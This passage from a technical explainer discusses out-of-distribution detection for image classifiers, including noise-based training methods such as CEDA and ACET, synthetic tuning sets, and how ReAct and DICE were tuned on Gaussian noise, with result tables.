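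Suppose the network leaves its logits unchanged when the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels is below 0.015, and sets them all to 0 when it is above. Its answers on most clean photographs stay the same, so the first term of the loss hardly changes. On the noisy copies, all the class probabilities become equal, which minimises the second term. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal with ordinary fur also falls below 0.015, so the detector accepts it as readily as before. A real network would only approximate this switch, but its early filters can easily measure these differences.

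Pure noise avoids the contradiction over the dog because the outliers no longer show a known object, but the network can still rely on the same simple cue. Photographs of other things don't offer that cue if their colours, textures and processing match those of the ID images, so the network has to find differences more closely related to what the images show.

Variety among the outliers matters as well as realism. Using CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. By contrast, reducing the number of outlier images taken from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset to 50,000 made almost no difference. A noise generator can produce any number of images, but they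 would all have the same few statistics.

When Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network to detect, it got better at detecting the hardest OOD images but slightly worse at detecting noise. Adding some noise images to the real photographs used as training outliers might prevent that decline, though the final test would then need to use synthetic images generated in other ways.

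### Training on the worst image near each noise sample

Hein and colleagues train with noise instead of real outliers. Their theorem about ReLU networks suggested that adjusting the softmax after training could not prevent high confidence far from the training data, so they changed the training. Half of each batch consists of training images, and the other half of blurred noise and blurred pixel permutations.

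They tested a simple version, CEDA, which lowers the network's confidence on the noise images as drawn. The fuller version, ACET, first looks for a worse image close to each one. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_{k}\,\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. For each noise image $Z$, the program proceeds as follows:

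1. It changes every pixel value slightly in whichever direction raises the network's top probability.
2. It repeats this for 40 steps of 0.0075, never moving a value more than 0.3 from where it began.
3. It updates the network to lower the top probability on the image it has reached, $u$.

The search is useful because random noise samples cover very little of the space around them, so a network can have low confidence on every noise sample used in training and still have high confidence a short distance away. Hein and colleagues used a stronger, 200-step search for the final test. The table gives FPR95 with MSP.

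| Network's training data | Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Drawn noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Searched noise | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| | House numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| | CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| | Classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| | ImageNet photographs | 69.8% | 70.4% | 67.8% |
| House numbers | Drawn noise | 32.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
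| | Searched noise | 100.0% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| | CIFAR-10 photographs | 34.8% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| | Classrooms | 32.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| | ImageNet photographs | 34.0% | 23.2% | 11.3% |

The perfect results on drawn noise are not very informative, because Hein and colleagues generated the test noise the same way as the training noise. The results on searched noise are more informative. With CEDA, both networks still failed on almost every searched image, while ACET withstood a search five times as long as the one used in its training. ACET had little effect on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate on its own test images was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with ACET.

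The gains on natural images were uneven. ACET cut the CIFAR-10 network's error on house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8% but changed its error on the three sets of object and scene photographs by at most 2 percentage points. A network trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, but the house-number network improved on every set of photographs. The MNIST network's error fell from 12.1% to 0.3% on pictures of clothing, but only from 37.4% to 31.3% on handwritten letters.

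Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the OOD images resemble the ID images in structure. Low-level statistics could account for much of this. House numbers tend to be smooth and simply coloured, like blurred noise, so a network trained to give low confidence on blurred noise will reject many of them. An unfamiliar animal has much the same colours and textures as the CIFAR-10 animals, and training on blurred noise does not teach the network to lower its confidence on those.

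ACET's training on blurred noise did not fully carry over to another kind of noise. Hein and colleagues repeated their test on the ACET networks with scaled and clipped uniform noise. The CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on only 3.4% of the images, compared with nearly all of them after ordinary training, but the house-number network was still that confident on 50.2%. The median scaling factor for the house-number network was 49.8, which makes about 98% of the values pure white, so these images look very different from the blurred noise in its training.

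Both of Hein and colleagues' methods penalise only the highest class probability. In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), who train on real outliers, found that lowering the top probability with a similar penalty can raise another class's probability, which then has to be lowered too. They therefore penalise the distance of every class's probability from $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Hein and colleagues' networks still reached equal probabilities on noise, where the average top probability was 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.

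### Tuning sets made from ID photographs

Tuning on samples from the OOD set under test, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN, assumes that the researcher knows what will turn up in use. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to keep the test sets unknown, so they chose $\lambda$ using synthetic images. Apart from uniform noise, all of these come from ID photographs:

- **Arithmetic mean:** each pixel is the average of the same pixel in two photographs, like a double exposure.
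- **Geometric mean:** each value is the square root of the product of the two values, so the result is dark wherever either photograph is dark.
- **Jigsaw:** the program cuts a photograph into 16 equal patches and shuffles them.
- **Speckle:** the program adds noise in proportion to each pixel's value, so bright areas become grainier than dark ones.
- **RGB ghosting:** the colour channels shift sideways and change places, which leaves coloured outlines.
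- **Inversion:** some or all of the colour channels turn into negatives.

This set covers a wider range of image statistics than noise alone. For example, averaging two unrelated photographs of equal contrast lowers the standard deviation to 71% of its original value but leaves neighbouring pixels similar, while speckle mainly adds fine detail. A setting that works on all seven types is less likely to depend on a single cue.

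The drawback is that most of these images still show known objects, so under the strict definition they are not OOD. The average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph contains both animals, and an inverted photograph of a horse still shows a horse. A researcher who chooses a detector's settings by how well it rejects these images may end up with a detector that is good at noticing odd colours or processing.

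Some evidence suggests that settings chosen on synthetic images can be good enough. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers on real outliers, tuned the weights of the loss on synthetic images, and then applied the Gram-matrix detector. For a house-number classifier, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 14.3% with the Gram detector alone to 1.7% with the combination. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 on house numbers fell from 18.6% to 12.8%. These gains reflect both the tuning and the training on real photographs, so they show only that synthetic tuning did not make the method ineffective. Sastry and Oore's comparison is less encouraging, since ODIN and the Mahalanobis method did worse when tuned on altered ID images than when tuned on the OOD set itself.

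### Settings chosen on Gaussian noise

Two well-known detectors were tuned on Gaussian noise alone. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) capped the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To choose the cap, they tried seven percentiles of the feature values on ID images and measured FPR95 on noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 90th percentile gave the lowest FPR95. The next table shows how the same caps performed with the energy score on natural images, averaged over four sets of photographs of species, scenes and textures.

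| Limit on features | FPR95 on natural OOD images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th percentile | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th (chosen on noise) | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 85th | 34.1% | 72.9% |
| 80th | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 74.6% | 67.1% |
| 10th | 74.7% | 1.2% |

The limit chosen on noise was also the best of the seven on natural images. This is encouraging, but a random choice would have picked the best limit one time in seven. Five of the limits beat having none, so tuning on noise mainly had to avoid the two lowest, which were worse than no limit.

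The agreement also has a plausible explanation. ReAct works because OOD photographs drive some features far above their usual values, which inflates the logits. Sun and colleagues checked that Gaussian noise has a similar effect, and *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) likewise reports overly high feature values for Gaussian noise in a ResNet-50. If noise produced unusually small features in some other network, a cap would lower the scores of ID photographs but not those of the noise. Tuning on noise would then favour a high cap or none, regardless of which cap was best for photographs.

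DICE, from Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, removes weights from the last layer instead of capping features. For each feature $i$ and class $c$, it computes the average contribution to the logit over the training images,

$$v_{ic} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[w_{ic}\,h_i(x)\big]$$

where $w_{ic}$ is the weight. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions, sets the rest to zero and computes the energy score from the new logits. The idea is that a known class depends on relatively few features, while an OOD image activates many others in an erratic way. Dropping those others makes the scores of OOD images less variable.

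DICE drops a share of the weights, and Sun and Li also chose that share using Gaussian noise. They describe the chosen value as close to the best one for natural OOD images. On ImageNet, DICE lowered the average FPR95 on the same four sets of photographs from 58.4% to 34.8%. But performance was not very sensitive to the share. With a CIFAR-100 network, dropping 10% of the weights already brought a large improvement, and performance changed little as the share rose moderately, then began to worsen at 99%. Almost any sensible tuning set would therefore have led to an acceptable value.

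Choosing between whole detectors is a harder test of tuning on noise, and Bitterwolf and colleagues' results are mixed. With EfficientNetV2, adding ReAct to the energy score made detection much worse on both Gaussian noise and NINCO's photographs, so a user who tested on noise would have been right to avoid the combination. With DeiT3, MSP and the energy score both rejected all the Gaussian noise, so it could not distinguish them, although energy did much worse on NINCO. Adding pixel permutations to the test would have wrongly favoured energy, which did better than MSP on those images. Noise can therefore expose a very bad setting, but it is a poor guide to which of two reasonable detectors will cope better with unfamiliar objects.

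### Tuning on real objects

Krumpl and colleagues keep their synthetic images for the final test and tune on images of real objects. Their sorting machine photographed 57 classes of non-food items, such as glass and stones. They used 10,000 images from six of these classes, together with held-out ID images, to tune every detector that needed it, and kept the other 51 classes for testing.

None of the 25 synthetic types was used for tuning, so the scores on them are independent evidence, unlike ODIN's original scores on noise. The scores on the other non-food items are less independent because, although those classes are new, the images come from the same machine, with the same camera and blue background as the tuning images.

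This approach suits a factory, which can collect images of the stones and glass it expects to find among its almonds. Elsewhere such images may be hard to get. Krumpl and colleagues chose detectors that do not require OOD samples because these are often unavailable in practice, but they still used 10,000 of them to tune the detectors with adjustable settings. A user without such a collection might see worse results.

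Such a user could instead hold out some known classes, train a classifier on the rest, and choose the detector's settings using the held-out classes as OOD images. They would then train the final classifier on all the classes. This requires an extra training run and assumes that the settings still suit the final network. But the tuning images would share the ID images' camera, processing and general appearance, so the detector could not score well merely by detecting noise.
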